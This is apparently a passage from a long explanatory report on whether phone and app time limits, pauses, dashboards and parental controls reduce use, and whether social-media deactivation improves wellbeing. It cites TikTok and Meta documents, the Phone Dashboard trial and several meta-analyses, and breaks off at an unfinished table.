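*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a TikTok project manager as writing, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to the number of daily users and to retention, meaning keeping people on the app. That differs from helping teenagers stop when they meant to, which would have been a good reason not to aim for fewer minutes. An executive called the break videos "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

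TikTok's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, responded that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said the company had robust safeguards and had introduced default screen-time limits voluntarily. His objection about context is fair, because readers have seen only the passages that Kentucky's lawyers chose to quote. Seeing the full plan for the experiment could change how they interpret the threshold for redesign. The media-coverage metric is harder to defend, because favorable coverage wouldn't show that the limit had helped teenagers.

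### The test of hidden likes

Break prompts and time limits reduce engagement when they work, so they inevitably conflict to some degree with a company's usage targets. Changes unrelated to time can create the same conflict. In January 2020 Instagram ran an experiment called Project Daisy that hid the number of likes on posts. Earlier research had suggested that getting fewer likes was associated with worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls.

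According to Platformer, the states alleged that Meta estimated hiding like counts would reduce its advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long maintained that the study's results were inconclusive. It made hiding likes optional in May 2021, according to a timeline from Instagram. In the settlement with the states, it has now agreed to hide the counts by default for teenagers.

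Both accounts of Project Daisy could be true. A company records every ad it sells, so it can estimate its revenue precisely. Effects on mental health are harder to detect, because people's moods vary for many other reasons and researchers usually have to ask people how they feel. If managers want clear proof of a benefit before they accept a small but well-measured loss of revenue, they will reject many changes that would have helped, even if they never decide that revenue matters more than teenagers' mental health.

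### Parental controls

Parents can set firmer limits than teenagers set for themselves, but very few do so through Instagram. According to Chapman and Steinberg, 0.38% of young Instagram users in the United States had parental supervision on March 24, 2025. On Facebook, the share of minors with parental supervision was 0.15%.

Chapman and Steinberg also give a far lower figure for Instagram, 0.0038%, which is probably a slip. The table in Christakis's report gives supervision for the same date as 0.0038, with no percent sign, and its other entries make sense only as fractions. For example, it lists Quiet Mode as 0.1352. That would be about one user in 740 if it were a percentage, but as a fraction it is 13.5%, which is at least in the same range as the 8.7% that came up in court. So 0.0038 almost certainly means 0.38%.

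The plaintiffs blame Meta's design for the low enrollment in supervision. Setting it up takes several steps by both the parent and the teenager, and a teenager can avoid it by opening a second account. The rules for Teen Accounts may also keep enrollment down. According to Christakis, users under 16 must enroll in supervision and get a parent's permission before they can loosen the default settings. Families who are content with the defaults therefore have less reason to enroll, so if 97% of younger teenagers keep them, low enrollment is partly to be expected.

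Meta's count also misses parents who limit Instagram in other ways, such as using Apple's Screen Time to block the app at nine or keeping the phone in the kitchen overnight. But it includes parents who enroll, look at the weekly total once and never set a limit.

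## Do the features reduce use?

Some of the features reduce use modestly. In a trial with nearly 2,000 adults, those who could set their own daily limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, YouTube and web browsers, a drop of 16%. But those limits were stricter than the ones on most phones, and about half of the saved time went to other apps. Dashboards seem to reduce use less than limits do. A short pause before an app opens has cut the number of openings by more than half, but fewer openings don't necessarily mean less time spent.

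### Why would anyone want a limit?

It is a little odd to set a limit on your own phone, since anyone who wants to stop after 30 minutes could just stop. Economists explain it with present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, sets out the usual model. Let u₀ be how good or bad the present moment is, and u₁, u₂ and so on the same for later moments. Ignoring ordinary discounting, which hardly matters over a few days, a person chooses whatever gives the highest value of

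u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

where β is less than 1. If β is 0.5, everything that comes later counts for half. Tomorrow and next month get the same discount, so β makes no difference to a choice between two later dates. It matters only when one of the consequences is immediate.

Suppose Ben decides at lunchtime how long he will scroll through videos that night. Each ten minutes is a bit less fun than the ten before, and each adds 6 points of tiredness the next day. His β is 0.5.

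| Minutes of scrolling | Fun | Tiredness tomorrow | Net value at lunchtime | Net value in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 9 | 6 | +1.5 | +6 |
| 10–20 | 8 | 6 | +1 | +5 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 6 | +0.5 | +4 |
| 30–40 | 5 | 6 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 40–50 | 4 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
| 50–60 | 2 | 6 | −2 | −1 |

At lunchtime the fun and the tiredness are both in the future, so Ben halves both. Scrolling is worth it while the next ten minutes offer more than 6 points of fun, so he plans to stop at 30 minutes. When he gets there, the next ten minutes offer 5 points of fun right away, and he halves only the tiredness, to 3. He carries on until minute 50 because he now weighs the fun and the tiredness differently, not because anything surprised him or he had the facts wrong.

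Whether he wants a limit depends on whether he expects to overrun. Economists call him naive if he expects to stick to his plan, and a limit then looks pointless to him. If he is sophisticated, he knows he will carry on and would gladly let the phone stop him at 30. Most models allow for people in between, who expect to slip but underestimate how far. Laibson thought there was little real demand for commitment devices. People in experiments sometimes accept a restriction but rarely pay for one, and few businesses sell restrictions as such. Web-blocking software and deleting apps were among the exceptions, and Laibson reports saving thousands of hours by removing a chess game from an iPad.

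The table also shows why a limit with an "ignore" button is weak. When the message appears at minute 30, Ben compares 5 points of fun with 3 of tiredness, as he would have without it. A compulsory wait can change the comparison. If the wait is long enough that the fun no longer feels immediate, he halves the fun as well, and 2.5 points don't outweigh 3. The model doesn't predict how long the wait must be.

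Habit makes the problem worse. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat a habit as a stock that use fills up and time drains:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and a larger stock makes further use more appealing. With ρ at 0.5, an extra hour now adds 30 minutes to the stock next period and 15 minutes the period after. So when Ben overshoots one evening, he becomes more likely to overshoot again. By the same mechanism, someone who cuts down for a few weeks should find it easier to use the phone less afterwards, which an experiment can check.

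### A twelve-week trial of self-set limits

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phones or social media. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app built for the study, which recorded the app on the screen every five seconds. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent a total of 153 minutes a day at the start. Their results cover the 1,933 people who completed the study.

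A random 60% of participants could also set a daily limit for each app. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before the limit, then closed the app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. A fifth of these participants could get extra time immediately, while the rest had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes or could not get it at all.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of people set one tight enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Across the twelve weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps 22 minutes a day less than people who couldn't. The difference was still 19 minutes in the final week, so novelty can't explain much of it. When offered a choice between cash and three more weeks of access to the limits, 58% would give up some money to keep access, and the average was $4.20. This is more demand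 for commitment than Laibson had found elsewhere.

In a separate lottery, a quarter of the participants won the chance to earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from the six apps over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day for the next three weeks and by 12 for the three after that. The habit model predicts this pattern. The cut made during the payments also shows that many people could give up far more time on these apps than the limits removed, for quite a small reward.

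Allcott and colleagues fitted their model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate is more than double the measured effect of the limits because it includes habits that build up over the long run, and it relies on assumptions about how demand and habits behave. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same trial, puts the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, who have little to gain from a limit, and above 100 minutes for 13%.

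The trial probably overstates how much limits reduce use when people find them on their own phones. Its surveys asked participants for their ideal screen time and then guided them through setting limits to match, and the researchers expect that only offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. Uptake on Instagram suggests how much smaller. If the 89% of participants who set limits produced the whole effect, they each saved about 25 minutes a day on average. On an app where 2% of users set a limit, the same saving would lower average use by half a minute a day.

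Ruru Hoong had already studied Apple's version of the tool in a smaller experiment, *Self control and smartphone use* (2021). Hoong encouraged some people to adopt limits, which allows a comparison without forcing a limit on anyone. The participants used social media more than they predicted and more than they wanted. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hoong found limits on iPhones can reduce time in the apps they cover. Users can override these limits, so the result is some evidence that even a weak limit helps people who agree to try one.

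### Does seeing the number help?

A dashboard doesn't change Ben's incentives, and at minute 30 he may already know how long he has been scrolling. The information should mainly help people who have lost track of time or who misjudge what they lose by scrolling for an hour.

Zimmermann, in *Your screen time app is keeping track*, followed 242 people in a field study. Tracking made them better informed about their phone use but was less likely to reduce it. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram*, cite a similar finding by Zhang and colleagues that dashboards and pop-up nudges made people aware of their screen time without making them feel more in control. In their own two-week study, 25 students often underestimated their time on social media, an error a dashboard could correct.

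Notifying people of their screen time may work better than leaving the figure in a settings menu, at least for a while. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) tested such notifications over three weeks. In the first week, before the notifications began, participants averaged 41 hours and 27 minutes on their phones. In the second, notifications told them how long they had spent in their apps, and the average fell by 6%, to just under 39 hours. In the third, the notifications stopped and the average rose to 42 hours and 27 minutes, an hour more than in the first week. The study compared the same people from week to week, so an exam or a holiday could account for some of the change, but the quick rebound suggests that a week of feedback doesn't change a habit.

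Prompts can lose their effect even while people still receive them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an earlier study of smartwatch prompts in which screen time dropped at first, but the reduction shrank within two weeks.

The Phone Dashboard trial also offers an indirect clue about dashboards. The control group's version of the app showed people their daily and weekly totals, and they looked at it for about a minute a day. Their use stayed fairly steady over the three months. Because everyone in the trial had a dashboard, the 22-minute reduction is the effect of adding limits to one, and the data can't show what the dashboard did by itself.

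Eddington and colleagues cite earlier findings that muting notifications, the other common feature, doesn't always reduce phone use, and that people who worry about missing something may check their phones more often to compensate.

### A pause before the app opens

The app "one sec" intercepts an attempt to open a chosen app, makes the user wait a moment, and then offers the option of not opening it. *Before You Scroll Again* reports that actual openings fell by 57% over six weeks in a field experiment with 280 people. Google's Pause Point works in much the same way, with a ten-second wait.

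This is a large effect, but the number of minutes it saves depends on how people use the app. Dev, who opened an app thirty times a day for three minutes each, would open it about 13 times. If those visits stayed at three minutes, his daily total would drop from 90 minutes to 39. But he might stay longer each time because he had to wait to get in. A pause does little to shorten Carla's single 90-minute sitting, so it seems best suited to habitual checking.

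The "one sec" result also reflects several features at once. *Behavior Change Support Systems from a Self-Control Theory Perspective* (Enkmann, 2026) lists them as a waiting period, a reminder of the user's goal and a button for backing out. The wait may reduce use because temptation fades, as in the present-bias model. Or the wait may matter very little, and the button may reduce use by prompting people to consider whether to continue, which they had not done before. A designer who wants a shorter wait would need to know which explanation is right.

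### When a limit becomes an allowance

A limit can also increase use. Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin (2023). In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a daily limit with the app's own tool, and then used TikTok for two more days. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, although most participants had been spending much less than that. Only the 29% who picked the lowest option, 40 minutes, benefited from their limits.

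Everyone in that experiment set a limit, so it can't separate the effect of limits from other differences between the two pairs of days. The laboratory and online experiments, which can isolate that effect, gave more than 3,000 adults five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and something dull that paid, such as transcribing text. Setting a limit on the fun activity usually made no difference or increased the time people spent on it. Only very low limits, of 10 to 40 seconds, reduced that time.

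The researchers think limits can increase use because people treat them as budgets. Someone who allows $10 a month for coffee feels free to spend all of it, and someone who allows an hour a day for TikTok feels free to use the whole hour. Few people notice the increase. In one experiment, 51% believed the limit had reduced their time, and only 8% correctly said it had increased it.

The apparent conflict with Allcott and colleagues' Phone Dashboard trial may come from differences between the limits. Silverman's were reminders that people could ignore, and many were higher than the time people would have spent anyway. The limits in the Phone Dashboard trial closed the app, and participants had set them well below their usual use. Behaviour in a six-minute experiment may also be a poor predictor of behaviour over three months with a phone. Together, the studies suggest that a limit has to be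 lower than current use to reduce it. Nesi suspects that a 60-minute default could even encourage a teenager who was happy with 25 minutes to spend longer, though these experiments tested only adults.

ScienceAlert reports on a 2026 trial in which Sachdeva and colleagues tested who should choose the target for cutting phone use. They divided 149 volunteers into three groups for 35 days. One group chose a cut of 10%, 20% or 30%, another was assigned a cut of 14%, and the third had no goal. Volunteers with a goal earned a small payment for each day they met it.

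| Group | Change during the 35 days | Change over the next 28 days, without payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own goal | −49 minutes a day | −16 minutes a day |
| Had a goal of 14% | −23 minutes a day | −11 minutes a day |
| No goal | +11 minutes a day | +2 minutes a day |

The researchers suggest that people work harder for a goal they picked. But those who picked 20% or 30% may have cut back more because their goal was larger. Giving the second group the same mix of targets as the first would distinguish between these explanations. Most of the advantage had disappeared a month later, and because participants were paid, the result is weak evidence of what an unpaid phone setting would do.

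### Where the saved minutes go

Limits reduce use less than they could, in large part because people override them. If participants in the Phone Dashboard trial had kept strictly to their limits, and otherwise used their phones as they had before the trial, they would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. The measured reduction in the six main apps was 22 minutes a day, and Allcott and colleagues attribute the difference primarily to people asking for more time. Most of them had to wait for it, unlike users of most built-in tools.

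People also shift some of their use to other apps. Participants with limits spent 12 minutes a day more on apps outside the six, where they had been less likely to set limits, so the net saving on the phone was about 10 minutes. They also reported about 4 extra minutes a day of social media, browsing and YouTube on other devices. That figure relies on participants' memory and is barely statistically significant, but if it is accurate, the total saving falls to about 6 minutes a day, about a quarter of the headline figure.

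The people who were paid to cut down did not do this. Their use of other apps hardly changed, and they reported using the six services less on other devices too. The paper does not explain the difference.

Whether moving to another app counts as failure depends on the app. Participants wanted to cut Facebook by 22% on average but were content with their use of email, maps and news, and wanted slightly more time for music and podcasts. Someone who swaps 12 minutes of Facebook for a podcast has probably got what they wanted from the limit, but they gain nothing by swapping it for another feed. *MyTime* (Hiniker, Hong and colleagues, 2016) measured time in the apps that each person considered a poor use of time. Over two weeks, 23 people cut their time in those apps by 21%. The sample is tiny, but this measure reflects people's goals better than total screen time does.

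People also give up on the tools. In the Phone Dashboard trial, only about 4% permanently switched off the limits, but participants received most of their payment at the end, and only if they had kept the app installed. People outside the trial have no such reason to keep a tool that annoys them. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes HabitLab, a tool whose users tended to start with hard interventions and drift towards easy ones, while still hoping to return to the hard ones.

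Finally, the volunteers in these studies differ from the average phone owner. People who install an app that delays Instagram presumably want to use Instagram less. This was less of a problem in the Phone Dashboard trial, because its ads didn't reveal the topic and 42% of participants thought they used their phones the right amount. But of the 3.3 million people shown the ads, only 26,101 clicked and fewer than 2,000 finished the study. The participants were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults in general. Reweighting the sample to resemble the population made the estimated self-control problem larger, but it can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to complete a three-month phone study.

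### Which designs reduce use the most?

Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, according to the earlier work that Lukoff and colleagues review. They describe a trade-off in which people tap "Ignore Limit" if a limit is too weak, and get frustrated and abandon the tool if it is too strong. *Before You Scroll Again* also cites a systematic review in which lockouts worked better than notifications, but users often resented them. A phone that locks at 30 minutes may greatly reduce use for the few people who keep the lock, but do nothing for those who remove it in the first week.

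*Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) covers 62 papers published by June 2021, 37 of which evaluated a working tool, and includes a meta-analysis of the tools' effect on time spent. The overall effect was "small to medium", which by convention means between a fifth and a half of a standard deviation, the usual spread between people. Monge Roffarello's summary of the work reports significant short-term effects in seven papers.

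The studies were poor. They were typically short (21 days, for example) and relied heavily on young university students. Few had a control group, so a drop in use could mean only that people joined during a week of unusually heavy use and then returned to normal. Few took the tool away afterwards to see what happened. Monge Roffarello concludes that the tools don't work in the long term because they fail to build new habits, but also says that the experiments were too short to assess long-term effects, which undercuts that conclusion. The Phone Dashboard trial found a reduction that lasted twelve weeks, but it never removed the limits to test whether the reduction would last without them.

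Enkmann's review covers 72 features from 49 studies and sorts them by how they are supposed to work. Features that change the situation, such as blocks, pauses and real-time feedback, had a significant effect in 20 of 24 cases (83%). Features that work on people's thinking, such as goal setting, did so in 20 of 38 (53%), and exercises meant to train self-control did so in 3 of 10.

The comparison is mostly between features for different problems, so it doesn't prove that friction works better than information. Only 19 of the 72 features dealt with digital behavior, a category that includes online shopping and security as well as screen time, and 17 of those 19 changed the situation. Nearly all the features aimed at people's thinking were for diet, exercise and the like. Their lower score may only mean that it is harder to get people to exercise than to close an app.

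Within the situational group, the kinds of feature that phones offer came out close together:

| Type of feature | Significant effect |
|---|---|
| Reminders of a goal | 7 of 7 |
| Tracking one's own behavior | 6 of 8 |
| Blocking, removing or delaying | 4 of 6 |

Tracking did slightly better than blocking here, contrary to most of the other evidence, but one more success for blocking would have reversed the order. Enkmann also counts any statistically significant result as a success, whatever its size, so a large trial that cut use by one minute would score the same as a small one that cut it by an hour. Enkmann calls the pattern preliminary for these reasons, and compares situational tools to a prosthesis because they probably help only while someone is using them.

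The best-supported conclusion is that a limit works better when people set it below their current use and can't dismiss it with one tap. The Phone Dashboard trial is good evidence that limits like this work, and TikTok's internal test, in which a limit with a passcode cut teenagers' use by about 1.4%, is at least consistent with the second condition. But the two studies also differ in many other ways, including the users' ages and whether they asked for a limit, so the override alone can't explain the gap between their effects (16% and 1.4%). A pause probably reduces habitual opening of apps, but the evidence that it reduces total time is weaker. Dashboards probably have a small effect that fades.

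Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned override delays of different lengths, which allows a direct test of strictness. Comparing the groups would show how much each extra minute of waiting reduces use and how many people it drives away. The 2026 brief describes that analysis as forthcoming.

The evidence is weaker still for teenagers. The Phone Dashboard trial had no participants under 18, and the 2026 brief warns that adolescents may show little demand for commitment devices because they haven't yet decided how much social media they want. Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, reviewed 70 interventions for people aged 10 to 24. They considered nine ready for wider use, including apps that add a pause, but noted that little is known about effects beyond three months. Another 18, including the platforms' own tools for setting limits and blocking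 apps, were already in wide use without proper evaluation.

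## Does less use make people better off?

Adults who cut their phone or social media use substantially for a few weeks tend to feel slightly better. The gain is small in the largest experiments and bigger in some small ones. Researchers have hardly tested the effect of cutting use on anyone under 16.

A time limit improves wellbeing only if it reduces use and the reduction makes people better off. Trials of limits and pauses mostly tested whether people used their phones less. To test whether less use helps, researchers often pay people to leave a service for weeks and compare them with people who stay or leave only briefly. These deactivation experiments measure the effect of a far bigger change than most phone settings produce.

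### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). The researchers randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts. More than 90% complied.

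People who left Facebook gained an hour a day. They said they spent more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 of a standard deviation (SD).

Whether they were better off overall depends partly on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would see a small gain, since people reported more happiness and less depression and anxiety. Someone whose objective list includes knowledge would also count a loss, because participants' knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD. The evidence conflicts for desire theorists. About 80% of the people who left Facebook agreed that leaving had been good for them, but the median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks, and a month without it lowered the amount people asked for by at most 14%. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers or the payments people asked for are the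 better guide.

Some of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to leave for one week. Because everyone took a break, participants couldn't easily guess which group was supposed to feel better. Meta employees worked on the study, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

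At the end, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The longer break improved the combined score by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. A gain of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, more than four times as much. The Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested.

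About a quarter of participants also let the researchers log their phone use. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but only 9 minutes less on their phones, because they spent most of the saved time on other apps. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it, but about as long on their phones as before, so any benefit they got can't have come from less screen time. Allcott and colleagues think the benefit came mostly from swapping one kind of app for another, which a dashboard's daily total wouldn't show.

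### Trials that halved phone use

Trials that restrict the whole phone have found larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop. Half started two weeks later and served as the control group until then.

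In the group that started first, phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Wellbeing rose by 0.46 and mental health by 0.57, in the paper's units, and participants did better on a computer test of sustained attention. During the block, they reported spending more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature, and sleeping slightly more.

Those units make the effects look bigger than the Facebook ones. Castelo and colleagues divide the average improvement by the spread of people's improvements, whereas the Facebook studies divide it by the spread of people's scores. Scores vary more than improvements here, so the Facebook method gives a smaller number. On the trial's seven-point scale, wellbeing rose by 0.40 points in the first group and 0.09 in the control group, a difference of 0.31. The published standard errors imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 1.16 points.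 Dividing by that gives a gain of about 0.27 SD, which is still three times the gain from leaving Facebook in 2018.

The paper also reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. But some people improve over any two weeks, even without the block. Among those still waiting to start, 47% improved in wellbeing, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention. If the three outcomes moved independently, 86% of this group would have improved on at least one. The outcomes are related, so the true share is probably lower, but the 91% is still weak evidence of how many people the block helped.

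Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The averages include people who gave up early, so a block that everyone kept might have done more. But 83% of participants were motivated to use their phones less, and all participants knew the study was about phones and wellbeing, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Expectations are less likely to explain the attention result, since people can't improve their score just by saying they feel more focused.

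In *Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health* (2025), Pieh, Humer and colleagues asked 58 healthy students in Austria to keep their phone use to two hours a day for three weeks, while 53 others carried on as usual. The first group averaged 129 minutes a day and the second 264. By the end, the first group scored 1.5 points higher on a 25-point wellbeing scale, or about 0.4 SD, and had fewer depressive symptoms, less stress and better sleep. Anxiety and body image didn't change significantly.

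The students who cut down were soon using their phones as much as the control group again. Six weeks after the trial, sleep was the only main outcome on which the groups still differed, possibly because the control group's sleep had worsened. The students knew which group they were in, and only those who cut down wore a fitness tracker, which may have affected how they felt. With 111 participants, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

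### Why do reviews of the experiments disagree?

Several reviews have pooled experiments like these, and some found no benefit. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combined ten studies of giving up social media completely, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Ferguson reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from 27 studies of mental health.

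Other reviews found small improvements. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) found a wellbeing gain of 0.17 SD across 32 trials and called this weak support for restriction. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of 0.23 SD. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) found that symptoms improved by 0.25 SD across ten trials. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 experiments and found improvements of 0.22 SD for depression and 0.36 SD for wellbeing. Those experiments differ so much that the plausible range for the 0.36 figure runs from 0.10 to 0.63.

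The length of the experiments explains some of the disagreement. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalyzed Ferguson's 27 studies and found a benefit of about 0.16 SD in those that lasted at least a week. People on very short breaks may still miss their phones when researchers survey them. In Castelo's trial, people who had blocked the internet rated their mood a little higher with each text-message survey over the two weeks. But neither Burnell and colleagues nor May and colleagues found a consistent effect of length. The 2020 Facebook experiment was longer than any comparable earlier study, and its effect was still small.

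Small samples are probably part of the explanation too. The 35 experiments averaged about 200 people each, and their combined 7,160 participants were fewer than half the number who finished the 2020 Facebook experiment. Small studies give erratic results. Among earlier experiments, one with 140 people found a gain of 0.47 SD and one with 151 people found 0.02. If researchers publish striking results more readily, the published average will be too high. May and colleagues corrected for this and still found an effect, so selective publication may not explain the whole effect.

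Results can also depend on which outcome is measured. A Danish trial, *Effects of limiting digital screen use on well-being, mood, and biomarkers*, asked 89 families either to cut recreational screen use to less than three hours a week per person or to carry on as usual. After two weeks, the adults who cut down reported better wellbeing and mood, but their levels of the stress hormone cortisol hadn't changed. Cortisol may be too crude a measure to detect a modest improvement in mood, or people who had gone to that much trouble may have wanted to report that it had worked. The 2018 Facebook experiment raises a similar doubt, because wellbeing improved in the surveys but not significantly in daily text messages about how people felt.

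The effect also depends on what people give up and what they do instead. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that people who leave social media can lose support and information, such as news from friends or a team that organizes there. Castelo's participants could still call and text, and they spent more time on things that are usually good for people. Exercise isn't the whole explanation, because in *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, using the phone an hour less a day for two weeks improved mental health more than an extra half hour of exercise did. Doing both seemed to ease people's initial craving.

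Most participants in these studies are young adults, with an average age of 23 in Burnell's review. According to ScienceBlog, a 2026 review by Lind found that none of the 40 randomized experiments on restricting social media included anyone under 16. It also found that people felt worse after cutting back in several of the experiments. The Danish trial did include children, and Patient Care Online's *Family-Wide Limit on Screen Media Use Improves Youth Mental Health* reports fewer emotional and peer problems among those aged 4 to 17. But whole families cut down on all recreational screen use, so the children may have benefited from more of their parents' attention.

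Teenagers may also have more to lose by quitting social media on their own. If one girl deletes Instagram, she misses what her friends are planning, but if all her friends delete it too, they have to make plans some other way. Nearly all the experiments take individuals off social media, so they can't measure this difference. A planned trial, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, will ask whole groups of friends to cut their screen use together for four weeks.

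### Why total minutes are a weak guide

People are poor at reporting their own phone use. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* calls such reports "notoriously unreliable", and people can misjudge where their time goes as well as the total. In 2018, people who left Facebook reported spending less time online in other ways too. In 2020, the researchers had phone logs and found that about three-quarters of the time saved on Facebook went to other apps. Habits may have changed between those years, especially during the pandemic, but people may also not notice the time they spend on whatever replaces Facebook.

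Even with accurate logs, heavier phone use could be linked to low mood because people who feel low use their phones more. The 2018 experiment found a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of heavier and lighter users would have suggested. In the 2020 data, such comparisons overestimated the effect in some cases, underestimated it in others, and sometimes got its direction wrong. Estimates from following the same people over time had similar errors.

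Screen-time totals also combine very different activities. Suppose an hour of late-night scrolling lowers Ben's wellbeing by 0.2 SD and an hour of video calls raises Ana's by 0.1 SD. On average, an hour of phone use lowers their wellbeing by 0.05 SD, which doesn't describe the effect on either of them. If they each cut that hour, Ben's wellbeing rises and Ana's falls, but their dashboards show the same improvement.

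Researchers have tried to separate good use from bad by distinguishing active use, such as posting and messaging, from passive browsing. Pieh and colleagues cite reviews in which active use had a small positive effect and passive use a slightly negative one. Other researchers who divided use further, into private messages and public browsing, found no average effect on young people, though individuals differed. The 2018 experiment found little evidence that Facebook was better for active users. So far, the distinction hasn't produced a much better measure than minutes of use.

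Time of day ought to matter, since phone use at 11 p.m. is more likely to replace sleep than use at lunchtime. People slept a little better or longer in both trials that restricted phones, but neither trial compared late use with daytime use. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) tried a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. with some 13- to 17-year-olds, a limit of 15 minutes a day with others, and deleting the apps with a third group. But it was a small study of what the teenagers said about the experience, and it wasn't designed to measure effects.

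Effects also vary from person to person. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Facebook users over 35 gained more from leaving than younger ones did. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results need to be replicated. In Castelo's trial, the people who worried most about missing out gained the most from being cut off.

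An average can therefore hide serious harm to a minority. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) distinguishes whether social media measurably affects teenagers' mental health across the population from whether it is safe for them. If one teenager in twenty lost 1 SD of wellbeing and the other nineteen gained 0.05 SD each, the average would hardly change. Limiting everyone's time would be a clumsy way to help that one teenager, because it would also restrict the other nineteen.

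### How much good could a weak limit do?

Combining the two steps gives an estimate of a particular feature's benefit. In TikTok's own test, its one-hour limit cut teenagers' average use by about 1.5 minutes a day, or one-fortieth of an hour. If using an app for an hour less a day raises wellbeing by 0.1 SD, and the effect is proportional, the expected gain from the limit is 0.0025 SD. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 50.1st.

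A trial would need an enormous number of people to detect this. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Because the effect is squared, a feature that saves half as many minutes needs four times as many people.

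| Daily reduction | Expected gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 22 minutes | 0.037 SD | 11,700 |
| 10 minutes | 0.017 SD | 56,500 |
| 1.5 minutes | 0.0025 SD | 2,500,000 |

The second row is based on the reduction in phone use from the Phone Dashboard trial, in which people set their own limits. The trial measured the change in use well, but with fewer than 2,000 participants in total, it was much too small to detect the expected gain in wellbeing.

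A trial of a weak feature will therefore nearly always find no significant effect on wellbeing, whether the feature does a little good or none. With 1,000 teenagers in each group, a trial of a limit that saves 1.5 minutes would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, the same as for a limit that did nothing. Finding no significant effect wouldn't prove that using TikTok less is no help to teenagers, or that the time they spend on it is harmless. It makes more sense to check first whether the limit changes use, which takes far fewer people, and to test wellbeing only if the change is large.

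If the 1.5-minute average reduction comes from one teenager in forty cutting an hour a day, that teenager gains 0.1 SD on the same assumption, but the average gain across everyone in the trial is still 0.0025 SD. If researchers could identify these teenagers beforehand and test the limit only on them, 1,570 in each group would be enough to detect the gain.

The figure of 0.1 SD is an assumption, though the experiments give it some support. Dividing each gain by the time people saved gives a rough figure per hour:

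| Experiment | Minutes saved a day | Gain | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
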